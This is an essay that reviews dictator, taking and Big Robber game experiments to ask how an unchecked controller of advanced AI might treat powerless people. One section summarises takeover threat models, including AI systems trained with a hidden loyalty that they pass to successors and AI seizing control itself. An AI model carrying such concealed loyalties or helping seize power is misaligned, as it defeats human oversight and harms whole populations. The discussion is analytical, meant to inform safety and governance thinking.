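# What dictator and taking game experiments imply about unchecked controllers of advanced AI

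## The dictator game and the question about people who control AI

The dictator game is an experiment in which one person (the dictator) starts with a sum of money (the endowment) and decides how to divide it with another person (the recipient), who must accept the result. Economists and psychologists have run the game since the 1980s to see how much people give away when nothing obliges them to. On average, dictators give away more than a quarter of the endowment.

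The results also interest people who think about advanced AI, because if AI systems could do the work of employees, soldiers and officials, a person or small group controlling them might no longer need anyone else's labour, votes or obedience. There has never been such an unchecked controller, whom nobody else could stop, punish or replace, so we have no record of how one behaves. But the dictator game does let ordinary people decide alone, for a few minutes, how much of a few dollars another person gets.

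### The rules, and where they come from

In a dictator game with a $10 endowment, the experimenter seats the dictators in one room and the recipients in another, then pairs them at random without telling anyone who their partner is. Each dictator decides how much of the $10 to pass on. A dictator who passes $3 leaves with $7. If the dictator passes nothing, the recipient leaves with only whatever fee the experimenter pays for turning up. Somebody who cared only about money would keep all $10. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) remark in *Dictator game giving* that "game" is a bit of a misnomer, since only one person makes a decision.

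In the older ultimatum game, the proposer divides the money in the same way, but the recipient can refuse the offer, which leaves both with nothing. If the recipient refuses an offer of $1, the proposer loses $9 and the recipient loses $1. A recipient who cared only about money would accept even a cent, and a proposer who also cared only about money and expected this would offer no more. But when Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, had students in Vancouver divide $10 under these rules, the average offer ranged from $4.21 to $4.76 across classes, and the average minimum that students would accept ranged from $2 to $2.60. Such offers are hard to interpret because a proposer may think an even split is right or may just be afraid of a refusal.

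Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler removed the recipient's power to refuse an offer. They had 161 psychology students at Cornell divide $20 with an anonymous classmate, either by keeping $18 and giving $2 or by splitting it evenly, and 122 of them (76%) split it evenly. The researchers rightly considered this stronger evidence of fairness than any ultimatum offer, but two features of the design made the students look more generous than they were. Students who would have liked to keep $13 had to either take $18 and look greedy or split the money evenly. Also, only eight pairs were paid, so each student had about a one in twenty chance that the choice would cost them anything.

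In a less well-known second part of the experiment, students could share $10 evenly with somebody who had split fairly, or $12 evenly with somebody who had not. Nearly three quarters gave up the extra dollar to reward the fair classmate and leave the other with nothing. The recipient in a dictator game cannot punish the dictator, but outside the laboratory there are usually bystanders who would give something up to do so.

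Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, ran the version closest to the modern game. Their dictators could choose from a full range of divisions, and in the main sessions all of them played for real money. With $10 to divide, 79% gave something and 20% gave half. The most common gift was $3. The proportions did not change detectably when the endowment doubled from $5 to $10, but they did when the money was imaginary.

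### How much dictators give

Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled 131 papers published up to 2010. About 64% of dictators gave something, and the average gift, counting those who gave nothing, was about 28% of the endowment.

Hardly any dictators behave like that average, which combines a sizeable group who give nothing with a larger group who give quite a lot. A little over a third keep everything, about one in six split evenly, roughly one in twenty hand over the entire endowment, and most of the rest give less than half. The 64% who give anything give a little over 40% of the endowment on average (28% divided by 64%).

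Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, put the typical average gift lower, at roughly 20%, with the same 60-odd per cent giving something. Grech, Nax and Soos (2022), in *Incentivization matters*, rechecked Engel's data and found 286 wrong standard errors and ten wrong averages, but most of the conclusions held after the corrections. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) had rechecked the study earlier and reported one important exception, that dictators give less when they can also take.

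In the corrected data, other things equal, dictators who had earned their endowment gave about 17 percentage points less of it than dictators who had received it from the experimenter. Recipients who had done something to earn a share got about 13 points more. Most experimenters hand the money out, so the 28% figure mostly describes how people share windfalls.

### What the right to refuse is worth

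*Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) quotes pooled results for both games. Proposers in the ultimatum game offer 40% on average, and recipients refuse 16% of positive offers, while dictators give 28.3%. On a $10 endowment, the right to refuse, which is the recipient's only power over the proposer, is therefore worth roughly $1.20 to the recipient. Without it, the recipient loses nearly a third of the ultimatum offer but still receives the rest.

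This comparison is crude, because the two averages come from different sets of experiments with different participants, and a difference between averages cannot show who changed their behaviour. But Forsythe and colleagues compared the two games within a single study, also found a significant difference, and concluded that fairness alone cannot explain what proposers offer.

One experiment seems to show a much larger effect from removing the partner's power to punish. In a 1995 study by Bolton and Zwick, as described by Bolton and colleagues, one player chose between an even split of $4 and an uneven one that left the partner with between 20 cents and $1.80. In one version, the partner could refuse and wipe out both payments. In the other, called the impunity game, a partner who refused an uneven split lost only their own share. When refusal cost both players, only 30% of the last fifty games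 ended with an uneven split that the partner accepted. In the impunity game, all fifty did.

The impunity result may overstate how selfish people become once the threat disappears. Everyone played ten rounds, and even the uneven splits added up to $10 for the partners out of the $40 available to each pair of roles. That is 25%, which is close to what dictators give. This reading is supported by later experiments by Bolton and colleagues, in which dictators based their gifts on the money available over the whole session, not in each game separately. So the impunity result may be a poor guide to what people would do if the rules guaranteed the recipient nothing, and the estimate of $1.20 is probably better.

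### Two accounts of why anyone gives

Economists call a concern for what others get a social preference, and Fehr and Charness (2024) describe a large and growing literature documenting such preferences. Two models of these preferences matter most here, partly because they predict different outcomes when the setting changes.

The first is inequity aversion, from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. A person who is averse to inequity dislikes having less than others and also dislikes, usually less strongly, having more. For a group of n people, where person i ends up with xᵢ dollars, the satisfaction (or "utility") of person i is:

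Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ / (n − 1)] × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ / (n − 1)] × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Σ means "add up over every other person j", and max(…, 0) means "count the gap only if it is positive". The first term is the person's own money. The second subtracts an amount for each person who has more, weighted by α (alpha), and the third subtracts an amount for each person who has less, weighted by β (beta). Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is not negative and is no larger than α. They also assume that it is below 1, because someone with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar just to be less far ahead.

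For a dictator with one recipient, only β matters. Passing on a dollar costs the dictator a dollar and narrows the gap between them by two, so the dictator gains from giving whenever 2β is greater than 1. With β at 0.3, keeping all $10 is worth 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7, which is more than the 5 from an even split. With β at 0.6, keeping everything is worth only 4, so the dictator splits evenly. The model thus predicts gifts of nothing or exactly half, except from someone whose β is exactly one half, who is indifferent. It can't easily explain the $3 gift that was the most common choice in 1994. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this and suggest that, for a fair number of people, the dislike of being ahead doesn't grow in proportion to the gap.

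Under the formula, the β needed to make someone give rises with the size of the group. Suppose one person holds all the money and n − 1 others have none. Passing a dollar to one of them narrows that gap by two dollars and each of the other gaps by one. The total is n dollars, which the formula divides by n − 1, so giving the dollar raises the holder's utility only if β exceeds (n − 1)/n. The threshold is 0.5 with one recipient, 0.9 with nine, and just below 1 with a million. A person who would split $10 evenly with a single stranger could, with the same preferences, keep everything when facing a crowd. This result follows from the formula's choice to average the gaps and is not an experimental finding. Still, anyone who uses the model for rulers and populations has to deal with it.

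Two other assumptions would need to be re-examined. The model leaves out people who enjoy being ahead (those with a negative β). Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist but omit them because they hardly affect the outcomes of the games in their paper. The model also assumes that people compare themselves with the other participants, which is reasonable for strangers who enter a laboratory as equals. Fehr and Schmidt regard it as an empirical question whom people compare themselves with outside the laboratory.

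The second account is moral cost, the discomfort of doing what one thinks wrong, counted as a price against the money gained. Levitt and List write it this way:

Uᵢ(a, v, n, s) = Mᵢ(a, v, n, s) + Wᵢ(a, v)

Here a is the action a person takes, and v is the stakes, in money. The letter n is now the strength of the social norms against the action, not the number of people, and s is how closely others are watching. W is the value of the money. M is the moral payoff, which is negative when the action seems wrong, and more negative when the action harms others more, breaks a stronger norm or is watched more closely. Suppose keeping all $10 feels as bad as losing $6. Keeping it is then worth $4, while an even split with a clear conscience is worth $5, so the dictator splits the money. If the experimenter leaves the room and the bad feeling falls to the equivalent of $2, keeping everything is worth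 $8, so the same dictator keeps it all.

In this model, larger stakes increase both the money a person gains by acting selfishly and how wrong it feels to do so. Levitt and List expect the money usually to have the stronger effect.

Both accounts can explain the same $5 gift. An inequity-averse dictator cares about who ends up with what, even in private, whereas in the moral-cost model part of the generosity comes from norms and the audience. If that part is large, supervised experiments are a poor guide to how someone would behave without supervision.

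### Why AI enters

Rulers have always needed soldiers to carry out their orders, officials to run the state, and a large workforce to produce whatever they tax or take. Any of these people can refuse, so a ruler has been playing something closer to an ultimatum game than a dictator game, though a very lopsided one.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a few people seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey one person. The head of an AI company could have its systems trained with a hidden loyalty, which they then build into their successors, until some of them control military equipment. Or a few insiders could keep for themselves the systems that are best at designing weapons, breaking into computers and planning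 strategy. All three scenarios assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields.

The aftermath of the coup matters more for the comparison with the games. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could then replace even the allies who had helped. Forethought expects the resulting regime to be unusually stable and unaccountable.

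Power could also concentrate more slowly, without a coup. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that governments now have selfish reasons to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Those reasons would weaken if AI companies supplied most of the revenue, whether or not there were elections. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes much the same argument about AI that replaces labour. Hadshar does not treat the outcome as settled, since competition among AI developers could keep strong systems in many hands, and the runaway progress that would put one developer far ahead may never happen.

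*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* gives guesses by members of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, from 2% to 20%, of the probability that the head of an AI company uses AI to become, in effect, absolute ruler of the world. The guesses assume that AI systems do not seize control for themselves, so someone who thinks there is an even chance of that would halve them, to between 1% and 10%. They also cover only a lone company head, and AI Futures Project considers the probability higher once small groups are included. The accompanying story simply assumes a power-hungry chief executive, AI that reliably adopts its developers' goals, and outsiders who cannot check what those goals are.

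### The inference

If someone gained unchecked control of advanced AI, how would they treat everyone else? Some people answer by looking at everyday behaviour. *Aligned AI is dual use technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the median American gives nothing to global poverty programmes, and that the same is true among people hundreds of times richer than the average Nigerian. The dictator game seems to offer a more hopeful answer, since most participants give money to a stranger whom they will never meet and who can do nothing for them.

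The number of people who hold the power matters, however. If a thousand controllers each decided separately about a thousandth of the world's resources, the average gift would be the relevant number. A single controller is one draw from the distribution, and in Engel's distribution more than one in three dictators give nothing.

Whether someone draws the hopeful conclusion or the grim one, the step from the laboratory to the controller of AI needs the same four premises:

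1. The games reveal how people treat the powerless. What dictators do with the money has to reflect a lasting disposition towards people who cannot answer back, and not just a wish to look decent in front of an experimenter or a response to the particular options on the sheet.
2. AI could make most people powerless. The controller must be able to do without their work and their consent, so that they stand where the recipient stands.
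3. The controllers resemble the participants. The people who end up in command of advanced AI would have to be roughly as generous as the students and volunteers who take part in experiments, despite having reached a position that few people seek and fewer obtain.
4. The differences in setting do not reverse the result. A controller could take as well as give, would face billions of people instead of one, would have vastly more than $10 at stake, and could leave the unpleasant parts to subordinates or machines. The laboratory pattern has to survive all of that at once.

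## What happens when dictators may also take

In the games described so far, the worst a dictator could do to a recipient was to give nothing. An unchecked controller of advanced AI could do worse by seizing the houses, savings and land that other people already own. Economists have studied a very small version of this choice in taking games, which are dictator games where the dictator may also take some of the recipient's own money. Far fewer dictators give when they have this option.

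### List's four versions

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, recruited undergraduates at the University of Maryland and gave each of them $5. The dictators got another $5. A dictator who did nothing left with $10, and the recipient left with $5. In the first version, dictators could give up to $5 in steps of 50 cents. Of the 24 dictators, 17 gave something, and the average gift was $1.33, or 27% of the extra $5. These results are close to Engel's averages.

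In three other groups of students, the dictators had more options. Those in the second group could give up to $5 or take $1. Those in the third could give up to $5 or take up to $5, which was everything the recipient had. The fourth group had the same options as the third, but everybody first spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity's fund-raising drive, for which the dictators earned $10 and the recipients $5.

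| What dictators could do | Dictators | Share who gave | Median transfer | Mean transfer | Recipient's average final amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.00 | $1.33 | $6.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0 | $0.33 | $5.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$4.50 | −$2.48 | $2.52 |
| Give or take up to $5, after earning the money | 47 | 6% | $0 | −$1.00 | $4.00 |

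Adding a single option to take money halved the share of dictators who gave. When dictators could take everything, only five of 50 gave, and recipients lost an average of half their original $5 to dictators who had started with twice as much. Dictators who had earned the money were no more generous, but they took less. In that group, three gave, 13 took, and 31 did neither.

### Why final payoffs cannot explain the change

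Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion cannot produce this pattern. Suppose β, the weight on a dictator's dislike of being ahead, is 0.6. Giving $2.50 leaves both people with $7.50, which is worth 7.5 to the dictator. Doing nothing leaves the dictator $5 ahead, which is worth 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 7, and taking all $5 is worth 15 − 0.6 × 15 = 6. Taking is the worst choice, so adding that option should not change what this dictator does. If β is 0.3, the three choices are worth 7.5, 8.5 and 10.5, so the dictator gives nothing when only giving is allowed and takes all $5 when taking is allowed.

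Under the model, the share of givers should have been the same in every version, but it fell from 71% to 10%. Hardly anyone should have had a reason to stay at $10 and $5, but two thirds of the fourth group did.

The problem goes beyond this formula. Cox, List and colleagues (2024) point out in *Moral Costs and Rational Choice* that standard models assume people like a division less the further it is from their favourite. On that assumption, the 29% who gave nothing in the first version already include everyone who would have liked to take. When taking $1 became possible, the people who took it or gave nothing should still have made up 29%, but they made up 65%.

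Payoff-based models could still explain these choices if many people like taking $1 best, giving $2 second and doing nothing least. Those tastes would be odd but consistent, so Cox and colleagues think a different experiment is stronger evidence against the models. In *Taking, giving, and impure altruism in dictator games*, Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2014) offered every dictator the same final divisions of $20 but varied who held the money at the start. When the dictator started with all of it, the recipient ended up with $4.05 on average. That average rose to $5.01, $5.61 and then $6.59 as more of the money started with the recipient, and was $6.31 when the recipient started with the whole $20. Someone who cared only about the final division would choose the same one each time.

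### Repeating the experiment elsewhere

Nicholas Bardsley had already found a similar drop, in *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?* (2008), which circulated before List's experiment. In the most comparable version, dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. But both researchers used students in a laboratory, and some of List's groups were small.

In *Give and Take in Dictator Games* (2012), Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues ran a larger test online with Danish adults aged 21 to 84. The procedure was double-blind, so neither the recipient nor the experimenter could learn who chose what. The dictator provisionally held 200 kroner and the recipient 100, about $50 in all. When dictators could only give, 74% gave something. When they could also take up to 100 kroner, 34% gave something. The drop was about as large among men as among women and did not differ significantly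 by age or education.

The Danish experiment also tested whether confusion about ownership explains the drop in giving. Money from an experimenter has no obvious owner, so dictators might read the option to take as a hint that all of it is theirs. Cappelen and colleagues therefore had two further groups earn the money first. Dictators and recipients each earned 150 kroner for the same work, counting orange cells in grids. The share of dictators who gave still fell from 71% to 36% when taking was allowed, so confusion about ownership cannot be the main cause.

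The average recipient in Denmark lost about 21 of 100 kroner, while the average recipient in Maryland lost half. The median Danish dictator took nothing. Age may partly explain the difference, since the average participant in Denmark was 49 and, in pooled data from similar games, students take more than other people.

Zhang and Ortmann also found a sizeable drop when they rechecked Engel's pooled data. They report in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* that Engel had missed it because of how the option to take was coded.

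The newest replication gave a less clear result. In *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, Abraham and Krčál (2026) gave students in the Czech city of Brno €15 if they were dictators and €5 if they were recipients. When dictators could also take up to €3, the share who gave fell from 64% to 42%, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In another version, recipients first chose whether to enter the game, and the share fell only from 50% to 43%. Abraham and Krčál suggest that the available options affect dictators less when the recipient has chosen to take part. This remains a conjecture, because the two drops did not differ significantly from each other. Even if it is correct, it offers little reassurance about unchecked controllers of AI, because hardly anybody would have chosen to live under one.

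### Why fewer people give

List thinks that people use the options to infer what others expect of them. In the standard game, an experimenter hands somebody free money and asks how much they would like to share, so giving nothing looks mean. When the options run from taking $5 to giving $5, doing nothing is the midpoint and looks neutral. A dictator can also avoid being entirely selfish in many new ways, such as taking $3 instead of $5. If this is right, people should judge the same act less harshly when a worse one was possible.

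Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found that people judged giving nothing less harshly when the dictator could also have taken money. They paid volunteers to rate how socially appropriate each choice in a dictator game was. Volunteers could earn extra money only by matching the most common answer in their session, which gave them a reason to report the shared opinion instead of their own. On a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), giving nothing scored −0.75 when dictators could only give and −0.26 when they could also have taken $1. Gifts of $2.50 or more scored about the same in both versions.

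To connect these ratings with what dictators actually did, Krupka and Weber used a simple model:

satisfaction = b × (money for the dictator) + g × (rating of the choice)

Krupka and Weber estimated the weights b and g at 1.46 and 1.94 from the choices of List's students. One point on the rating scale was therefore worth about $1.33 to a dictator (1.94 divided by 1.46). The rating of giving nothing rose by 0.49 points when taking became possible, which made that choice about 65 cents more attractive. That matters when there is only $5 to share, and dictators could now also gain an extra dollar by taking it. The model reproduces the main changes in List's second version, including a sharp fall in even splits. But Krupka and Weber did not apply it to the version in which dictators could take all $5, so they tested the explanation only on the smaller of the two shifts.

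Bardsley's explanation casts more doubt on the whole method. According to Moffatt and Zevallos (2021), in *A Kuhn–Tucker model for behaviour in dictator games*, Bardsley thinks that dictators do what they believe the experimenter wants. People whose only options are gifts conclude that the study is about giving, so they give, but they conclude something else when they may also take. If this fully explained their behaviour, neither version of the game would reveal much about how people treat the powerless.

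The effect did not shrink much in Denmark when the experimenter was out of sight. People sat at their own computers under a double-blind procedure, and the share of givers still fell by 40 percentage points. This is evidence against the cruder form of Bardsley's explanation, which predicts a smaller effect in that setting, though people can also guess a study's purpose from a web page. The subtler form is hard to distinguish from a change of norms, because both predict a shift in beliefs like the one found in Brno. Dictators there who could only give thought that recipients expected to gain about €1 from them, while those who could also take thought that recipients expected to lose about 70 cents.

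A third possible explanation relies on the pleasure people get from giving, which economists call a warm glow. Korenok and colleagues use the example of a dictator who could take all of a recipient's $5 and takes $3. If leaving the other $2 feels the same as giving $2, the dictator gets the warm glow without giving any money. This would explain why the option to take reduces giving, and economists could keep their models with a small addition. Millner told VCU News (2014) that many people thought List's result violated the fundamental principles of economics, but that the team's first reaction was that it did not.

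Their $20 experiment showed that leaving money alone does not feel the same as giving it. If it did, recipients would have ended up with the same amount whoever held the money first, but they ended up with more when the dictator had to take it from them. Korenok and colleagues concluded that the "cold prickle" of taking is stronger than the warm glow of giving, and they came to agree with List that existing models could not explain the data. But a dislike of taking cannot by itself explain why dictators gave less once they could also take, because someone who hates taking could ignore that option and give as before.

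Cox and colleagues try to explain both findings with one theory, in which people judge a choice against two reference points: what each person held at the start, and the least that the recipient could have ended up with. Leaving a recipient with $5 was the meanest possible choice in List's first version, but in the third version it was $5 better than the minimum, so it could seem generous. Cox and colleagues designed the theory with these results in mind, so its fit to them is weak evidence, but they also report support from a new experiment. Some version of a shifting standard seems to be the best explanation for the drop in giving. A dislike of taking is more useful for explaining why dictators stop short of taking everything.

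### Why most dictators leave something

In Krupka and Weber's own experiment, one group of dictators started with $10 while their recipients had nothing. In the other group, both people started with $5 and the dictator could give or take up to $5, so the possible final divisions were the same. About three in ten dictators in each group ended up with all $10 (16 of 52 in the first and 16 of 54 in the second). Excluding the few dictators who left the recipient with more than half, 37% split the money evenly in the second group, where getting more than $5 meant taking from the recipient, compared with 17% in the first. Krupka and Weber had predicted this difference from their ratings, in which taking a little scored considerably worse than giving a little less than half.

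Similarly, 36% of the Brno students chose the most selfish option when they could only give, and 32% did when they could also take. Moffatt and Zevallos gave 69 dictators nine giving tasks and nine taking tasks. They also found a prominent group who chose the most profitable option every time. Among the rest, selfishness was lower in the taking tasks. These studies suggest that a minority take whatever they can get, while the majority's behaviour depends a good deal on the setting.

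The Maryland students were harsher, with half of them taking about $4.50 or more when they could take $5. List stresses that some dictators still did not choose the most selfish option, but suspects that nearly all would have with full anonymity and different wording. The double-blind Danish experiment gives some reason to doubt this, although it did not test List's wording.

People will even pay to avoid taking. In Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2018), *Taking aversion*, over 85% of dictators chose a giving game over a taking game with the same payoffs. On average, they would give up more than 31% of their endowment to avoid the taking game. They were paying to avoid the act of taking, not to leave the recipient with more.

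*Taking games* (Flage, 2024) pooled 39 experiments in which the recipient starts with all the money and the dictator can only take. Recipients kept 35.5% of it, compared with 27.5% in the matching games where the dictator started with the money and could give. Fourteen studies found that recipients did better in the taking version, three found that they did worse, and 16 found no significant difference. These results are compatible with List's because the experiments changed different things. List added worse outcomes for the recipient to the dictator's options, and recipients lost as a result. Most of the experiments in Flage's analysis kept the possible outcomes the same and changed only who held the money first, which modestly benefited recipients.

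Dictators take less when the recipient has earned the money. In Maryland, 28% of dictators took from recipients who had worked for their $5, and the average recipient kept $4.00, compared with $2.52 when recipients had not worked for the money. Flage finds the same pattern. The gap between the giving and taking versions is also much larger when whoever starts with the money has earned it, at about 0.7 standard deviations, compared with about 0.15 for windfalls from the experimenter. Part of that gap arises because dictators keep more of the money they earned themselves, so only some of it reflects respect for the recipient's earnings.

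The Danish experiment seems to contradict this, because earning the money made no difference there. Cappelen and colleagues note that List paid dictators twice as much as recipients for the same job, so people could disagree about who deserved what, whereas the Danes had all earned the same. It may matter more that the Danish recipients had earned 150 kroner but the experimenters provisionally assigned them only 100, so they had lost part of their pay before the dictator chose. In Maryland, the recipient's $5 was their whole wage. Perhaps people respect earnings mainly when they can see that specific money belongs to a specific person.

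It is unclear how strong the reluctance to take would be at larger sums. List reports that nearly twice as many students took $5 when that was allowed as took $1 when $1 was the limit. If taking carries a fixed moral cost, many students put that cost between $1 and $5. A fixed cost would be a weak safeguard, because a big enough prize would outweigh it. But the moral cost may instead grow with the amount taken, as in Levitt and List's model, and List's data are not enough to tell which is right.

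### When the options include other people's property

An unchecked controller would be more like the dictators in List's third version than those in the standard game, because it could leave other people with nothing. The finding that 64% of dictators give something is therefore a poor guide, and the share of controllers who would give anything of their own could be much lower. The share of dictators in the taking games who don't take everything is more relevant than the share who give.

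About three in ten dictators took all they could in Brno and in Krupka and Weber's experiment, and the share was probably higher in Maryland. A single controller of advanced AI might be the kind of person who would do the same. The other dictators left recipients with something, but each faced only one recipient, while players in the Big Robber game can take from 16 people at once.

If people judge themselves against the worst they could have done, more power makes it easier to feel generous. A dictator who can take everything can look kind just by leaving a part, whereas one who can take only $1 has to give something up. A controller who seized half of what everybody owned could likewise think of the other half as a gift. The shared opinions that Krupka and Weber measured might restrain such a person for a while. But outside the laboratory, people who break norms also have to fear punishment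 by bystanders, and an unchecked controller would not.

People treat what others already hold differently from what they hold themselves, which suggests that a controller would be more likely to respect existing houses and savings than to share new wealth, especially if the owners had visibly worked for what they had. If the controller's own AI systems produced most of the new wealth, it would start in the controller's hands and probably feel earned, and dictators are least generous with money they have earned. People who own a lot today would then have much more protection than people who live on wages and own very little.

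## Taking from many people at once

In the taking games, each dictator faced a single recipient, but an unchecked controller of advanced AI could take from everybody at once. The closest economic experiment is the Big Robber game, in which one person may take a fraction of the earnings of 16 others. In *The Big Robber Game*, Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ritschel (2018) wanted to reconcile the generosity people show in laboratories with the greed in recent corporate scandals. Their participants were ordinary students, and more than half took as much as the rules allowed.

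### The experiment in Cologne

*Social Preferences, Behavioral Rules, and Response Times* (Ritschel, 2019) describes the experiment in full. The researchers invited 640 students at the University of Cologne, 32 at a time. They made half of each group robbers and half victims, but called them only "Type I" and "Type II" in the instructions. Everybody earned money by playing a dictator game, an ultimatum game and a trust game, once in each role. In this trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter doubles it, and the second player decides how much to send back. Participants earned €11.15 on average from the three games.

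Each robber also chose whether to take 50%, 33%, 10% or nothing from the 16 victims in the session. The screen showed that these choices would bring in roughly €100, €66, €20 or nothing. At the end, the computer picked one of the 16 robbers at random and carried out that robber's choice. The victims could not resist or retaliate, and nobody could take anything from a robber.

Of the 320 robbers, 180 (56%) took half, 86 (27%) took a third, 47 (15%) took a tenth, and seven (2%) took nothing. Women took the maximum nearly as often as men, and economics students behaved much like everyone else. The 20 robbers whose choices counted gained €67 on average, and each of their victims lost about €4.

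Half of the robbers made this decision before they played the other games, and 62.5% of this group took the maximum, compared with 50% of those who decided afterwards. Ritschel suggests that playing the games may have given robbers some empathy for the victims, or just a better idea of how much they had already earned.

### Who took the maximum

When the same robbers played the dictator game, they gave away 21% of the endowment on average, not far below Engel's average for students. In the University of Zurich's *Generous with Individuals and Selfish to the Masses*, Alós-Ferrer describes them as selfish in large decisions that affect many people and generous in small ones that affect one person.

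That description fits some robbers much better than others, as Ritschel's figures show when they are set against what each robber gave as a dictator:

| Gift as a dictator, out of 10 points | Robbers | Took the maximum from 16 victims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 123 | 100 (81%) |
| 1 to 4 | 130 | 59 (45%) |
| 5 | 62 | 20 (32%) |
| 6 or more | 5 | 1 (20%) |

Of the 180 people who took the maximum, 100 gave nothing as dictators, so they were not generous with individuals either. The other 80, a quarter of all robbers, gave money to one stranger and took as much as they could from 16 victims. Nearly all the robbers who gave something as dictators (at least 190 of 197) also took something from the victims, though not always the maximum.

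How much someone gives in a dictator game predicts reasonably well who will take the most, but it is a poor guide to how much people will take. Even among those who split the money evenly with one stranger, about one in three took half of what 16 people had earned.

To look for signs of guilt, the researchers also offered everybody the chance to donate part of their earnings to a local animal shelter, before anyone knew whose choice would count. Robbers who had taken the maximum donated 2.6%, compared with 7.0% among the other robbers. The maximum takers had also decided faster, in 35 seconds instead of 42, which the researchers read as a weaker moral struggle. But another team repeated the experiment and did not find the difference in speed, so it is probably best ignored.

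### Why the number of victims might matter

Suppose everybody starts with €10 and the robber takes a fraction f from each of N victims. The robber ends up with 10 + 10fN and each victim with 10(1 − f), out of a total of 10(N + 1). The gap between the robber's share of the total and a victim's share is:

[10 + 10fN − 10(1 − f)] / [10(N + 1)] = 10f(N + 1) / [10(N + 1)] = f

The gap between the taker's share of the money and each victim's share does not depend on the number of victims. Taking half from one person produces a gap of 50 percentage points (75% against 25%), and so does taking half from each of 16 people (53% against 3%). But the taker's gain, 10fN, is €5 in the first case and €80 in the second. For someone who dislikes unequal shares, taking from 16 people therefore creates no more inequality than taking from one, while bringing in 16 times as much money.

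*Selfish to the Masses*, the researchers' piece on Springer Nature Communities, explains the result in a similar way. It compares a robber who takes half from 16 victims, creating a gap of 50 points, with a dictator who keeps everything, creating a gap of 100. The comparison is a little misleading, because the robber's gap is smaller only as a result of the rules limiting the theft to half. A robber who took everything from 16 people would also create a gap of 100 points. The general point is still correct, since a robber who wants a particular sum creates less inequality by collecting it from more people. Taking €5 from one person creates a gap of 50 points, while taking the same total from 16 people creates a gap of about three.

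Fehr and Schmidt's formula counts gaps in money instead of shares, and those do grow with the number of victims. It still favours robbing crowds. For a robber who is ahead of everyone else, the formula simplifies to:

U = (1 − β) × (robber's money) + β × (average victim's money)

Taking one more euro from each of N victims gives the robber N euros and lowers the average victim's money by one. The robber therefore takes when (1 − β)N is greater than β, that is, when β is below N/(N + 1). This is the same threshold as for giving to a crowd.

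| Victims | Gain from taking half | Robber takes if β is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | €10 | 0.67 |
| 16 | €80 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | €5,000 | 0.999 |

Someone with a β of 0.6 would not rob one person, because taking half is worth 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 5 = 9, which is less than the 10 from doing nothing. With two people, taking half from each is worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11, so the same person would rob them both. Since Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1, anyone who fits their model would rob a large enough population.

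As with giving, this happens because the formula averages the gaps, so each of 16 victims counts one-sixteenth as much as a single victim would. The Big Robber game can't show whether people think this way.

Ritschel's own example uses a different model, by the economists Bolton and Ockenfels, in which people care about their share of the total:

satisfaction = own money − 25 × (own share − equal share)²

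A person with these preferences gives a single stranger 3 units out of 10, but takes everything from 16 people who have 10 units each. Their dislike of inequality can outweigh a gain of at most 25 units, because nobody's share can exceed 100%, while the possible gain has no limit. The same person would also keep all of a 170-unit endowment when facing just one stranger. The size of the sum alone therefore produces the greed in this example, whereas in Fehr and Schmidt's model only the number of victims matters, and doubling every sum doesn't change the choice.

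The Big Robber game raised the stakes and the number of victims together, so researchers can't use it to distinguish between these explanations. They would need a version in which a robber could take €100 from one person. Ritschel acknowledges that the game is a new kind of experiment and not just a dictator game with higher stakes.

Both models also predict more greed than the researchers found. They predict that everyone who gave less than half as a dictator would take the maximum as a robber, but only 159 of the 253 robbers in that group did. The prediction was therefore right 63% of the time, not much better than the 56% from guessing that every robber would take the maximum. An obvious possible reason the other 94 took less is the reluctance to take seen in experiments with one recipient, which neither model includes.

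Other ways of caring about victims lead to different predictions about large numbers. Suppose a robber feels each euro that a victim loses as a loss of 60 cents. Each euro taken is then worth 40 cents on balance, so the robber will steal whether there is one victim or a billion. Now suppose that robbing people feels as bad as losing €20, however many victims there are. The robber then won't take €5 from one person, but will take €5 from each of five people, because the total of €25 outweighs the bad feeling.

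### Compassion and small losses

In many psychology studies, people are more willing to help one person than many, a pattern known as compassion fade. The University of Zurich suggests that harming many people may likewise be easier than harming one. *Harming Many People is Easier than Harming One* (The Arithmetic of Compassion, 2022) also connects the experiment with research on compassion fade.

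Taking from many people can be more tempting than taking from one, even for a robber who feels compassion for them. If concern grew with the square root of the number of victims, the robber would feel four times as much concern for 16 victims as for one, but would get 16 times as much money.

This research is mostly about helping, though, and may not apply to harm. People may give less per person to a crowd because a small gift seems to make no difference to such a large problem. That reason doesn't apply to a robber who takes half of everybody's money, since the taking clearly makes a difference. Without a one-victim version of the game for comparison, it remains a plausible hypothesis that harming many people is easier than harming one.

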